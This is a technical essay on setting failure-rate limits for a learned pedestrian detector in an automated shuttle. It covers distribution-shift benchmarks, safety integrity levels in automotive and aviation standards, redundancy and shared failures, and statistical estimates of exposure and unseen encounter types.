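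Lohn's networks were already several years old in 2020, but newer models show the same problem. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. On one set of questions, the mildest "glass blur", which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, more than most other corruptions did at high severity. Mild glass blur sometimes lowered scores more than strong glass blur did. In a case study in *VisMoDAl* (2025), accuracy dropped sharply at the fourth of five severities of artificial snow and partly recovered at the fifth.

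Average accuracy can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger corruption did more harm to answers that had been right on the clean image, but moved some wrong answers towards the right one. The paper attributes the apparent improvement to unstable predictions, not to greater robustness. This matters most for weak models, because they have many wrong answers that can become right by chance. The shuttle's component makes almost no errors in clear weather, so when fog changes its output, the change is nearly always for the worse.

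Estimating severity from the image doesn't solve the problem. *DRIVE-C* (2026) provides driving images corrupted in twelve ways, along with a baseline model that predicts an image-health score. The predicted score fell steadily as severity increased for only six of the twelve corruptions, and stayed nearly flat for snow and sensor noise. These results are a reason for the shuttle to measure weather with separate instruments, although the scores are not failure counts.

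### When distance predicts failure

Calculating a statistical distance from the training data is faster than measuring failures. If distance reliably predicted failure, engineers could set boundaries using distance alone. Two studies of traffic lights support this idea.

In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) trained a traffic-light controller in simulation on one hour of morning traffic at an intersection in Orem, Utah. They measured the distance between that hour and others by comparing the share of vehicles making each group of movements. In the training hour, 98% of vehicles got through and trips averaged 74 seconds. At a distance of 0.032, 89% got through and trips averaged 221 seconds. Two afternoon hours had similar distances, 0.067 and 0.069, but trips averaged 315 seconds in one and 635 in the other.

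Distance could not explain that gap, because the hours also differed in the total number of vehicles. The researchers therefore varied the two separately. With the total fixed, performance fell as the distance grew. With the shares fixed, the distance stayed at zero and could not reflect changes in the total, yet those changes affected trip times. Trips were fastest at about 4,000 vehicles, close to the training volume, and slower with either more or fewer. Extra traffic causes delays under any controller, so the slower trips on quieter roads are better evidence that unfamiliar traffic itself hurt performance.

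The researchers suggest that a road authority could stop using the controller at a distance of 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles. Anyone who wants to use that figure would need to repeat the measurements first, because the main text describes test patterns at distances from 0 to 0.6, while an appendix on the same experiments shows a scale that ends at 0.12.

The follow-up study, *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance* (Taschin and Tonguz, 2025), kept the total at 4,000 vehicles in all 20 simulated scenarios. Taschin and Tonguz prepared a learned controller and a conventional rule-based controller for each scenario and tested each one on all 20, which gave 400 results for each type. Their distance counts the five-minute intervals in which the flow differs between two scenarios by more than a tolerance that traffic engineers already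 use. Larger distances were associated with longer travel times, more strongly for the learned controllers. An older distance based on hourly totals, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, was a much worse predictor of delays, so the choice of measure mattered even for the same task. The new measure still left some variation unexplained.

The contrary evidence comes from traffic forecasting. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested two general-purpose forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on nine shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends or from peak to off-peak hours. In seven of the nine, the average error stayed the same or fell. Of the three shifts tested on data from San Diego, the shift to weekends had the smallest distance (55, against 93 and 142), but it raised Chronos-2's error by 29% and TimesFM's by 8%. The shift to off-peak hours had the largest distance, and both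 models' errors fell by about a third.

Part of the explanation is in how the forecasters treat their input. They subtract the average of the recent readings, divide by their standard deviation, make a forecast and then reverse both steps. For any forecaster f of this kind, any positive number a and any number b:

f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

Suppose 50 more vehicles pass a sensor in every interval. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new readings, which is the average amount by which the old set would have to move to turn into the new one, is 50. The forecast and the actual traffic both rise by 50, so the error doesn't change. The same would be true of any larger increase, so the distance could grow without limit while the error stayed the same.

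This can't be the full explanation, because measuring the distance on the standardised readings did not improve the predictions. Bishi and colleagues' distances also do not depend on the order of the readings in time. The San Diego failure was mostly on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. A change in the daily pattern could cause this without much changing the overall spread of readings.

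The study covers nine shifts in one field, and its negative correlation between distance and harm could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Whether a shift is harmless also depends on how errors are measured. San Diego's off-peak errors were smaller when measured in vehicles, but Chronos-2's percentage error there rose by 63% because traffic was so light.

Road tests of automated vehicles provide a milder example of the same problem. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of other vehicles cutting in during different weeks, with the driving software unchanged. A classifier could tell which week a recording came from 53.4% of the time, slightly but detectably better than guessing. The share of recordings with uncomfortable driving barely changed, from 6.24% to 6.08%. In a broader set of road scenes, however, it rose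 from 1.10% to 1.18% between the first day and the third, a relative increase of about 7%. Discomfort is not a safety measure, so neither result shows how the shift affected dangerous failures.

Lu and colleagues also predicted the later days' rates from the first day's results. They found groups of similar scenes that had become more or less common and reweighted the results to match, which cut the prediction error for the third day from 6.5% to about 1%. The method relies on the rate within each group staying the same from day to day. Shift levels need much the same property, because a measured failure rate for level 2 would otherwise become invalid whenever the mix of conditions within that level changed.

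Distance predicts failure when it measures something the component relies on and other influences stay fixed. The second traffic-light study met both conditions reasonably well. In the first, the distance left out traffic volume, which affected the controller. In the forecasting study, the distances mostly reflected changes in level, which the models remove. Distance also has no direction, so a move to easier conditions can count as much as a move to harder ones. The shuttle's camera might correct for fading light so well that a large drop in lux does no harm until the image becomes noisy. Engineers can use distances to decide which conditions to test first, but they should place the boundaries where failures rise.

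### Small drops from a poor starting point

Developers often report how much performance drops under a shift, as a percentage of normal performance. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, point out that a weak model's performance may drop very little because it was already poor. They tested models that predict where road users will move next, training each on part of a large driving dataset and holding back the most unusual 15% or so of the scenes. Their quality score compares a model with a simple baseline that uses only the vehicle's past movement. Their stability score compares the model with its own performance when the researchers split the scenes at random.

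One test held back the most safety-relevant scenes. The baseline's best prediction was off by 11.0 metres on familiar scenes and 11.3 metres on the held-back ones, an increase of 3%. The error of a stronger model, Wayformer, rose by 11%, from 2.1 to 2.4 metres. Ranking the two models by percentage increase would favour the baseline, even though its error on the held-back scenes was almost five times as large.

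The collision figures in the same test show the reverse. The share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user rose by 45% for the AutoBot model and by 27% for Wayformer. AutoBot's rate was still much lower, at 3.2% against 6.6%.

The boundary procedure avoids this mistake because its limits are absolute failure rates. A pedestrian detector that failed on 30% of encounters in sunshine and 33% in fog would have a nearly flat curve but would be at level 4 everywhere.

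The curve also has to measure the dangerous outcome itself. When Navarro and colleagues held out scenes crowded with irrelevant road users and removed those road users before testing, Wayformer's position error rose by 21% but its collision rate fell by 37%. An engineer could therefore judge this level more dangerous or safer depending on which metric they plotted. Removing the road users may explain part of the drop in collisions, since it left fewer to collide with.

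### How boundaries go wrong

Sometimes one kind of shift puts the levels out of order, as glass blur and snow did in the benchmarks. This shows up when the isotonic fit has to pool neighbouring strengths. Chance can easily produce 30 failures at 600 metres and 24 at 400 metres. But if there were only 5 at 400 metres, the lower bound at 600 metres (0.22%) would be above the upper bound at 400 metres (0.11%). The engineers should then look for a fault in the artificial fog or an oddity in the component, and keep both strengths in the higher level until they find the cause.

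A U-shaped response is easy to miss because detecting it requires tests on both sides of the training conditions. The shuttle's table sets a minimum of 1,000 lux for level 0 but no maximum, so low winter sun shining straight into the camera counts as in-distribution. Testing only in fading light would not reveal this mistake.

Combined shifts cause problems when two mild changes interact, producing a failure rate well above the sum of their separate rates. For the person pushing a pram at dusk, the separate rates add up to 0.2%, but the component fails 2% of the time. Tonguz and Taschin tested seven traffic patterns at each of 13 volumes, giving 91 combinations. Engineers can build a similar grid cheaply with artificial fog and darkness, but staging encounters with real people costs far more.

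Artificial corruption may also differ from real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested methods that label every part of a street scene, and those that did well on artificial corruptions also tended to do well on real photographs taken in bad conditions. The paper concludes that researchers don't need to collect such photographs. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeated the comparison with matched conditions, such as artificial fog against real fog, and also found positive correlations.

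Those results justify using artificial corruption to choose between models, but not using it alone to set a boundary. If one model failed on 2% of artificial fog images and 6% of real ones, and another on 4% and 12%, the correlation would be perfect, but the artificial rates would still be only a third of the real ones. For the shuttle, 6 failures in 500 real encounters at 400 metres would be enough to reveal a problem, because the lower bound on the real failure rate would be 0.52%, above the 0.41% upper bound from artificial fog.

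A sensible rule is to tighten a boundary based on artificial evidence but loosen it only based on real evidence. The fog curve suggests that visibility of 400 to 1,000 metres could move from level 2 to level 1. The engineers should keep this range at level 2 until they have recorded at least 600 real encounters near 400 metres without a failure, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.5%.

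Finally, a boundary may come from an older version of the component. Lohn compared separate networks, not successive versions of one, so his results are only indirect evidence of how far retraining could move a curve. Bishi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained the same forecasting network, Graph WaveNet, on two equally large datasets and tested it on weekends. Changing the training data alone roughly halved the average error, from 29 vehicles per 15 minutes with only weekdays to 15 with weekends included.

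The engineers can fix this by running every new version on the same recordings and recalculating the bounds. If the new version fails on 350 of 10,000 encounters at 200 metres, its failure rate is 3.5% and level 2 must end at 400 metres, even if the component has improved on average. The engineers also have to repeat the staged tests, including those with hand-cycles, because tests with artificial fog do not measure how retraining has changed the component's response to unfamiliar people.

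## What safety integrity levels ask of a learned component

The failure limits behind the shuttle's boundaries, such as 0.5% of encounters at level 1, are provisional because they aren't based on a decision about how much harm is acceptable. Industries usually record such decisions as safety integrity levels. Engineers developed these levels for conventional software and equipment such as valves and relays, so it isn't obvious what to count when applying their failure rates to a pedestrian detector, or whether the rates apply at all.

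### Failure rates in existing standards

The table lists the highest tolerable rate of dangerous failures for each grade. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous operation.

| Standard or field | Grade | Limit per hour | Limit per demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 (general) | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹ |
| | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
| | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
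| | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles, hardware only) | ASIL A | 10⁻⁶ (doubtful) | None |
| | ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁷ | None |
| | ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ | None |
| Civil aviation | Level D, minor | 10⁻³ (doubtful) | None |
| | Level C, major | 10⁻⁵ | None |
| | Level B, hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | None |
| | Level A, catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | None |

The hourly figures come from Lohn, who calls them approximate. Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, lists the same limits for the three most serious aviation classes but none for the mildest. Lohn's figure for ASIL A is also uncertain, because the hardware targets in ISO 26262 start at ASIL B. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, the bottom of the SIL 4 band, as the lowest rate anyone can claim for a system in continuous use. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group,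 confirms the per-demand limits.

In aviation, the rate applies to a failure condition, such as the loss of every cockpit display, and the letter applies to the software or hardware that could cause it. Regulators accepted a total risk of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for a whole aircraft from system failures that could prevent a safe landing. They assumed there were 100 such failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gave the limit of 10⁻⁹ for each.

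A SIL likewise covers a whole safety function. Schneider Electric, which makes control equipment, tells its users to add up the failure rates of all the parts in the chain and compare the total with the SIL's limit. The shuttle's chain runs from the camera to the brakes, so the learned component can account for only part of that limit.

The per-demand column in IEC 61508 applies only to functions that operate no more than about once a year. If the shuttle meets 20 pedestrians an hour, a component that fails on 1 in 1,000 encounters fails 0.02 times an hour, which is 2,000 times the limit for SIL 1. Using the per-demand column would wrongly place the same component in SIL 2.

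### How the loss of a driver raises the ASIL

ISO 26262 determines a hazard's ASIL from ratings of severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, with survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Exposure is a verbal rating of how likely the hazardous situation is, not a count of encounters per hour.

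The standard combines the three ratings in a table, which Lohn reproduces. Adding the numbers gives the same result as the table. A total of 10, which requires the worst rating on all three scales, means ASIL D. A total of 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, and anything lower needs no ASIL. Lohn's examples include unintended airbag deployment at D, failed brake lights at B and the failure of both rear lights at A.

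Suppose the shuttle's hazard is a failure to brake for a pedestrian. The engineers choose S2 (severe injuries, survival probable) because the shuttle is slow, and E4 because people cross its route all day. With an attendant who can reach a brake, they rate controllability C2, and the total of 8 gives ASIL B. Without the attendant, controllability becomes C3 and the total of 9 gives ASIL C, even though the camera and software haven't changed.

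ASIL B and C have the same hourly hardware limit, so moving from B to C mainly requires the shuttle's developers to follow stricter development methods. A faster vehicle with a severity of S3 would go from C to D, which has a hardware limit ten times stricter. Lohn expects automation to move some existing functions to higher ASILs in this way, because drivers will be less available to intervene.

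Operators can lower the exposure rating instead, for example by keeping automated vehicles in dry, sunny places. Suspending shuttle service in fog would reduce the shuttle's exposure to fog-related hazards, but not to pedestrians in general.

### From failures per hour to failures per image

Lohn converts an hourly limit into an accuracy for each image. He takes the mildest aviation limit, 10⁻³ per hour, and a system that processes ten images a second. In 1,000 hours, it processes:

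10 × 3,600 × 1,000 = 36 million images

If only one of them can be wrong, the accuracy has to be about 0.99999997. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, Lohn's lowest automotive level, only one image in 36 billion can be wrong. In 2020, the best classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, were wrong more than 1% of the time even with five guesses per image. Lohn concluded that AI had a reliability problem rather than a testing problem.

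Lohn's calculation treats each image as a separate demand and any error as a dangerous failure. Most of the shuttle's images contain no pedestrian close enough to matter, and missing someone in one frame does little harm if the component detects them a tenth of a second later. At 20 encounters an hour, the shuttle has 20,000 encounters in 1,000 hours. Allowing one dangerous failure in that time requires a success rate of 99.995% per encounter. The permitted error rate per encounter is 1,800 times Lohn's figure per image.

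Treating frames as independent can also make a component look far too safe. Suppose the shuttle fails to stop only if the component misses a person in ten consecutive frames, and the component misses people in 1% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a component that misses a person in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. If all the misses come from one pedestrian in a hundred whom the component never detects, it fails on 1% of encounters. The miss rate per frame is 1% in both cases, so engineers need to count failures over whole encounters.

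Even with this way of counting, a learned component appears unable to meet the hardware limit for ASIL C. At 20 encounters an hour, 10⁻⁷ failures per hour is one failure in 200 million encounters. The provisional limit for the shuttle's component in clear daylight is one failure in 2,000 encounters, a rate 100,000 times higher.

### Random and systematic failures

Many safety engineers would reject that last comparison because they don't apply hourly rates to software. Hardware failures are partly random. Nobody can predict when a non-defective relay will wear out, but the failure rate across thousands of relays is stable. A systematic failure has a definite cause, and engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, manufacture or operation of the system. ISO/IEC TR 5469 takes this definition from IEC 61508. Software doesn't wear out, so all its failures are systematic.

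*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 26262 sets failure-rate limits for hardware at the higher automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) but none for software. For software, the standard instead prescribes methods such as coding guidelines, automated code analysis and deliberate fault injection. On this account, a software integrity level specifies how carefully engineers must develop the software.

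Lohn quotes two other standards that warn against calculating a software failure rate. The US military's MIL-STD-882E describes estimating the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" and rules out doing so from historical data. According to DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they would that of a random hardware failure. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, classes both documents and ISO 26262 as standards that prescribe a process. Its own vehicle safety standards generally set performance requirements and tests for the product instead.

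The warnings are well founded, because a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing may fail in its first hour on a new route, and fixing one fault may introduce another. Lohn uses the rates as a rough guide but admits that treating integrity levels as mere failure rates does the standards a disservice.

However, good development practice is not direct evidence of safety. *Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012) found that the draft standard, like other industries' standards, substituted good software engineering for software safety. This substitution is harder to defend for a learned component, because some of the usual checks stop working. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives the example of structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run.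 Every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Reviewers also cannot trace individual weights to a requirement, as they could with lines of code.

Supporters of failure rates reply that a fixed network's failures become random through the inputs it meets. The network may always fail on the same image, but nobody can predict when that image will appear. Over many hours, the failure rate is:

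failures per hour = Σ (encounters per hour in condition i) × (share of those encounters on which the component fails)

The origin of the limits also supports this reply. The aviation figures started from the risk regulators were willing to accept, and a pedestrian hit because the system didn't detect them suffers the same injury whether a relay or a neural network failed.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but performs inadequately, such as a camera system in fog. Developers set a quantitative acceptance criterion for each hazard, instead of assigning an ASIL as they would under ISO 26262. They choose the number themselves because the standard doesn't specify one.

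The reply is convincing as long as engineers know which conditions the component will face. The shuttle's illustrative failure rates are 1 in 1,000 encounters at dusk and 1 in 20 in fog. If 1% of encounters are in fog and the rest at dusk, the component fails on 0.15% overall. If 10% are in fog, the same software fails on 0.59%. A failure rate therefore means little without a stated mix of conditions. Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions such as temperature, but manufacturers can state the range in which a rate is valid. Shift levels could define such a range for a learned component.

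This stops working at level 4, which includes objects nobody has thought of, because nobody can measure how often the shuttle will meet them or how often the component will fail when it does. More precise estimates for the known levels don't solve this problem.

Civil aviation offers a precedent. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance on airliner systems, exempts some evacuation equipment, including emergency lighting, from its general failure-probability rule. Evacuations depend on too many factors for anyone to determine the probability of each scenario, so the FAA requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. The shuttle's engineers could similarly use measured rates for levels 0 to 3 and add a design measure for level 4, such as a separate sensor that triggers the brakes for any solid object.

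Even when engineers have a failure rate for a component, they still need to develop it rigorously. Under IEC 61508, they can't claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system unless they designed it to the standard. A long test without failures can't fully replace rigorous development, because the test may not include the conditions that expose a fault.

An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Relays in 100 shuttles wear out on different days, but on a foggy morning, 100 copies of the same network may all miss the same kind of pedestrian. Lohn observes that differences between human operators give some protection against such fleet-wide failures. Whoever runs a large fleet should therefore be able to suspend the whole service quickly, even if the average rate is acceptable.

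### Redundancy and shared causes

A system can be more reliable than its parts. Through ASIL decomposition, engineers can meet an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B components, or an ASIL C requirement with one ASIL A component and one ASIL B component. Lohn notes that the components must be properly independent and redundant. The shuttle's engineers might assign ASIL A to the camera system and ASIL B to a lidar system, which measures distance with laser pulses, if either can stop the shuttle on its own.

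Independence matters more than it may seem. If each of two parts fails with probability p, and a share β of failures has a cause that affects both, the chance that both fail is approximately:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The 61508 Association works through an example with two shut-off valves, either of which is sufficient on its own. With the example's failure rates and yearly tests, one valve alone would fail on about 0.95% of demands, and two completely independent valves would both fail on 0.012%. If 10% of failures are shared, as the example assumes, that figure rises to 0.105%, almost nine times as high. Shared causes then account for about 90% of the remaining risk, so reducing the independent failures would achieve little.

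Suppose the shuttle's camera and lidar each fail on 1 in 2,000 encounters in clear air and 1 in 20 in fog, and that 3% of encounters are in fog. Each then fails on about 0.2% of all encounters. Multiplying the two averages suggests that both will fail on only 1 encounter in 250,000.

That estimate is wrong even if the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather. In fog, both fail on 1 encounter in 400. Because 3% of encounters are in fog, the overall rate is about 1 in 13,300, or 19 times the first estimate. If the two sensors also miss the same people in fog, such as those furthest away, the overall rate could be as high as 1 in 670.

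HSE recommends using diverse technology, physical separation and independent maintenance to reduce shared failures. A camera and a lidar are different technologies, but both need light to travel through the same air. Radar would probably share fewer failures with the camera, because fog interferes much less with radar signals than with light. Radar's own weaknesses would need separate tests.

The same problem affects a detector that monitors the component. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a system may use error-prone vision software to check whether it is still within its operating conditions. It also explains that learned monitors miss new objects because a network learns only the features its training task requires. A new object may look familiar if it differs only in features the network did not learn. Both the pedestrian detector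 and a monitor that uses the same network's features could therefore miss a hand-cycle.

The shuttle's separate visibility sensor avoids part of this problem, but it can't recognise a hand-cycle. Engineers should therefore test for independence at each shift level, because good results in clear weather don't justify assuming independence in fog. They should record both systems in the same encounters and count how often they fail together.

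### What the AI documents require

Engineers can now consult several documents on AI, but none appears to give a failure rate for a learned component. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, describes methods and risks but doesn't set requirements. According to the report, mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. Its table of contents includes monitors that switch to a back-up, supervision functions that keep behaviour within safe limits, and changes in the environment.

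ISO/IEC TS 22440 has the same main title and is still in preparation. Serbia's standards institute lists Part 3, on examples of application, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The draft may still change, so it isn't a stable basis for a safety requirement.

ISO/PAS 8800 has been available for road vehicles since 2024. Scholz and colleagues, from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, report that it adds robustness tests and OOD detection to the methods in ISO 26262. It also emphasises monitoring AI performance after deployment and managing distribution shift. They mention no numerical failure target for the AI component. Developers would have to derive one from their own acceptance criteria, as Hawkins did with the 95% requirement in his stop-sign example.

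Aviation regulators have so far kept learned components out of functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Bezzecchi and colleagues, from the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe guidance papers that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in 2021 and 2024. EASA will initially accept only components at level C or below, trained offline on labelled examples. Their failures can therefore be at most "major", a category limited to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

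EASA also asks for measured performance on independent data and for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. Standard bounds assume that the new data come from the training distribution. They would be useful at level 0 but wouldn't cover fog or a hand-cycle, so EASA's separate expectation of robustness in adverse conditions matters more for OOD input.

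The FAA has started with individual applications. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the FAA on the evidence needed to certify it. The function is at level D, and Collins chose it partly because a pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. The case is evidence that a learned component can fit into existing certification, but it offers little guidance for a component that has to stop a vehicle unaided.

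The two regulators are also helping to develop a joint industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides from August, describes the seventh draft. Like EASA's guidance, the draft stops at level C and covers only supervised models that don't learn in service.

The slides contain both sides of the dispute over software failure rates. They describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which is the traditional view. They also equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which implies that some errors are tolerable. A developer can reconcile the two by writing the tolerable error rate into the requirement, so that a model within the limit counts as correct. The component then needs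 a numerical target and a stated set of test conditions.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on the development process. The agency would like more evidence about the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to changes in input and a statistical level of confidence. A test at each shift level would measure similar quantities.

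However, the FAA's terms don't distinguish between OOD input inside and outside the ODD. Under those terms, unintended behaviour is what a model does outside its ODD, and the developer should cover the whole range of valid inputs inside the ODD with data. A hand-cycle on the shuttle's route would therefore count as a gap in the data. Full coverage is a reasonable requirement for a function with a few numerical inputs, such as the altitude adviser, but no dataset can cover everyone who might use a street. The National Academies point out that systems in open environments will encounter new objects even within their intended domain.

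The joint standard, ED-324, is also late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying use cases aren't due until June 2027.

The shuttle's engineers can use ASIL C to decide how rigorously to develop the conventional software and hardware. For the learned component, they need to set their own acceptance criterion in dangerous failures per hour, and to state the reasons for the number and the conditions it covers. The component's share of that criterion is its failure budget.

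## Estimating exposure and dividing the failure budget

The failure budget is a rate per hour, but tests measure how often the component fails per encounter. Multiplying that per-encounter rate by exposure, the number of encounters per hour, gives the hourly failure rate. If the shuttle has one level 3 encounter every 100 hours and the component fails in one in ten of them, these encounters cause one dangerous failure every 1,000 hours. If the true exposure is ten times higher, so is the hourly failure rate, and further tests of the component won't reveal the mistake.

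ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), leaves these figures to developers. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard requires encounters with unknown hazardous scenarios to be sufficiently unlikely. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but doesn't specify how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur.

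### Counting encounters

As an illustration, suppose the shuttle runs for 1,000 hours on a quieter route, with about 10 encounters an hour instead of 20, and its engineers grade all 10,000 encounters from the recordings.

| Level | Encounters in 1,000 hours | Exposure per hour | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9,400 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
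| 3 | 9 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0047 |

Each encounter counts once, however long it lasts. At ten frames a second, a person who waits beside the road for a minute appears in 600 frames, while a hand-cyclist who crosses in four seconds appears in 40. Counting frames gives the first encounter 15 times the weight of the second, although the component has to produce one correct output in each.

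The exposure count must not depend on the component being assessed. If the shuttle records an encounter only when its pedestrian detector finds someone, the log omits everyone the detector misses. A detector that misses half of the people at level 4 would halve the estimated exposure at that level. Engineers can avoid this by using lidar to count people or by watching a random sample of the recordings.

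The upper bounds in the table assume that encounters are independent, which is doubtful for weather. All nine level 3 encounters may come from one foggy morning, in which case they are closer to one observation than to nine. Logs from several seasons are therefore more useful for estimating exposure than the same number of hours from one month.

Large fleets could supply such data. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, describe a project by Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen that aims to use data from customers' cars to estimate how often driving scenarios occur. Storage, bandwidth and privacy limit what a car can send, so the method reduces each drive to a series of manoeuvres, each described by a few numbers. The paper outlines the method but gives no rates. How to represent all the correlations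 between the numbers is still an open question.

Weather records cover far more time than a new shuttle's logs. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) suggests using weather bureau data for rain, visibility and sunlight, and vehicle sales for the mix of colours and shapes on the road. But weather records only give the hours of each condition, and exposure also depends on how many people the shuttle meets in those hours. Suppose dense fog covers the route for 0.1% of service hours. If the shuttle meets 10 people an hour in fog, the exposure is 0.01 encounters per service hour. If the fog comes mainly in the morning rush, when the shuttle meets 30 people an hour, the exposure is 0.03. If most people stay at home in fog and the shuttle meets only three an hour, it is 0.003.

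Conditions can depend on each other, since rain both hides people and makes the road slippery. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this kind of dependence when they use exposure to argue that a risk is low. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists weather, crash, driving and road-maintenance data as possible sources for estimating exposure, but warns that developers will need to look at them in a completely new way.

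Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps. Suppose the shuttle runs for 3,000 hours a year, and a local transport manager knows that an annual carnival passes along the route with about 20 people in full-body costumes. That adds 20 / 3,000 ≈ 0.007 level 4 encounters an hour, seven times the figure from the log. The operator can remove this exposure by suspending the service that day. Where experts can give only a range, the engineers should use its upper end.

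Exposure also depends on how the vehicle behaves. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023) gives the example of ice plates falling from lorries. A vehicle that prefers motorways follows more lorries, so it is more exposed to this hazard. Likewise, a shuttle that stays in its depot during dense fog has less level 3 exposure than an estimate based on weather records alone would give. Engineers have to revise the exposure estimate whenever they change the rules for where or when a vehicle drives.

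### Encounters of a kind not yet seen

Even a long log omits some kinds of encounter, but engineers can estimate how common the missing ones are. Suppose they sort the 10,000 encounters into types, such as "person with a pram at dusk", and find that 12 types occur exactly once. If they remove one encounter at random, its type will be missing from the rest of the log only if the encounter was one of those 12, which has a probability of 12 in 10,000.

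The next encounter on the route is in almost the same position as the one they removed, so the probability that it will be of a new type is also about 0.0012. At 10 encounters an hour, the shuttle should encounter an unseen type about 0.012 times an hour, or once every 83 hours.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that the estimate solves a problem with dividing each type's count by the total, which gives all of the probability to types already in the sample and none to unseen types.

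The estimate also follows from a short calculation. Let pₓ be the probability that an encounter is of type x. The chance that type x is still unseen after n independent encounters is (1 − pₓ)ⁿ, so the expected probability of meeting an unseen type next is:

Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ

The chance that type x has occurred exactly once is npₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹. If f₁ is the number of types seen once, the expected value of f₁/n is:

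Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pₓ in each term. On average, f₁/n is too high by at most 1/n, which is 0.0001 for the shuttle.

An individual estimate can be further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is no more than:

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 10,000 encounters and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.051, over 40 times the estimate. Reducing it to 0.0012 would take about 18 million encounters. The actual error is probably much smaller than the margin, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of types. Even so, 0.012 an hour is an estimate, not an upper limit.

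The result also depends on what counts as a type. If the engineers treat a cello and a ladder as different types of large object, more types will occur only once. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied this effect with data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt gave 44 types, and dividing them again by intensity of movement gave 78. The share of the data in thinly covered types rose each time. They note that merging types can only lower the estimate of what is missing. Engineers should therefore define the types before they count, finely enough to separate cases that the component might handle differently.

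Repeated or related encounters can make the estimate too low, because a rare type that appears twice in one afternoon no longer counts as seen once. *Forking*, a 2026 study of language models, shows a similar problem in text, where neighbouring words are related. For word sequences in several frequency ranges, its Good-Turing estimates were between 86% and 94% of the observed share of new continuations. The estimates were also too low when both halves of the data came from the same source, so a change in the data wasn't the only cause.

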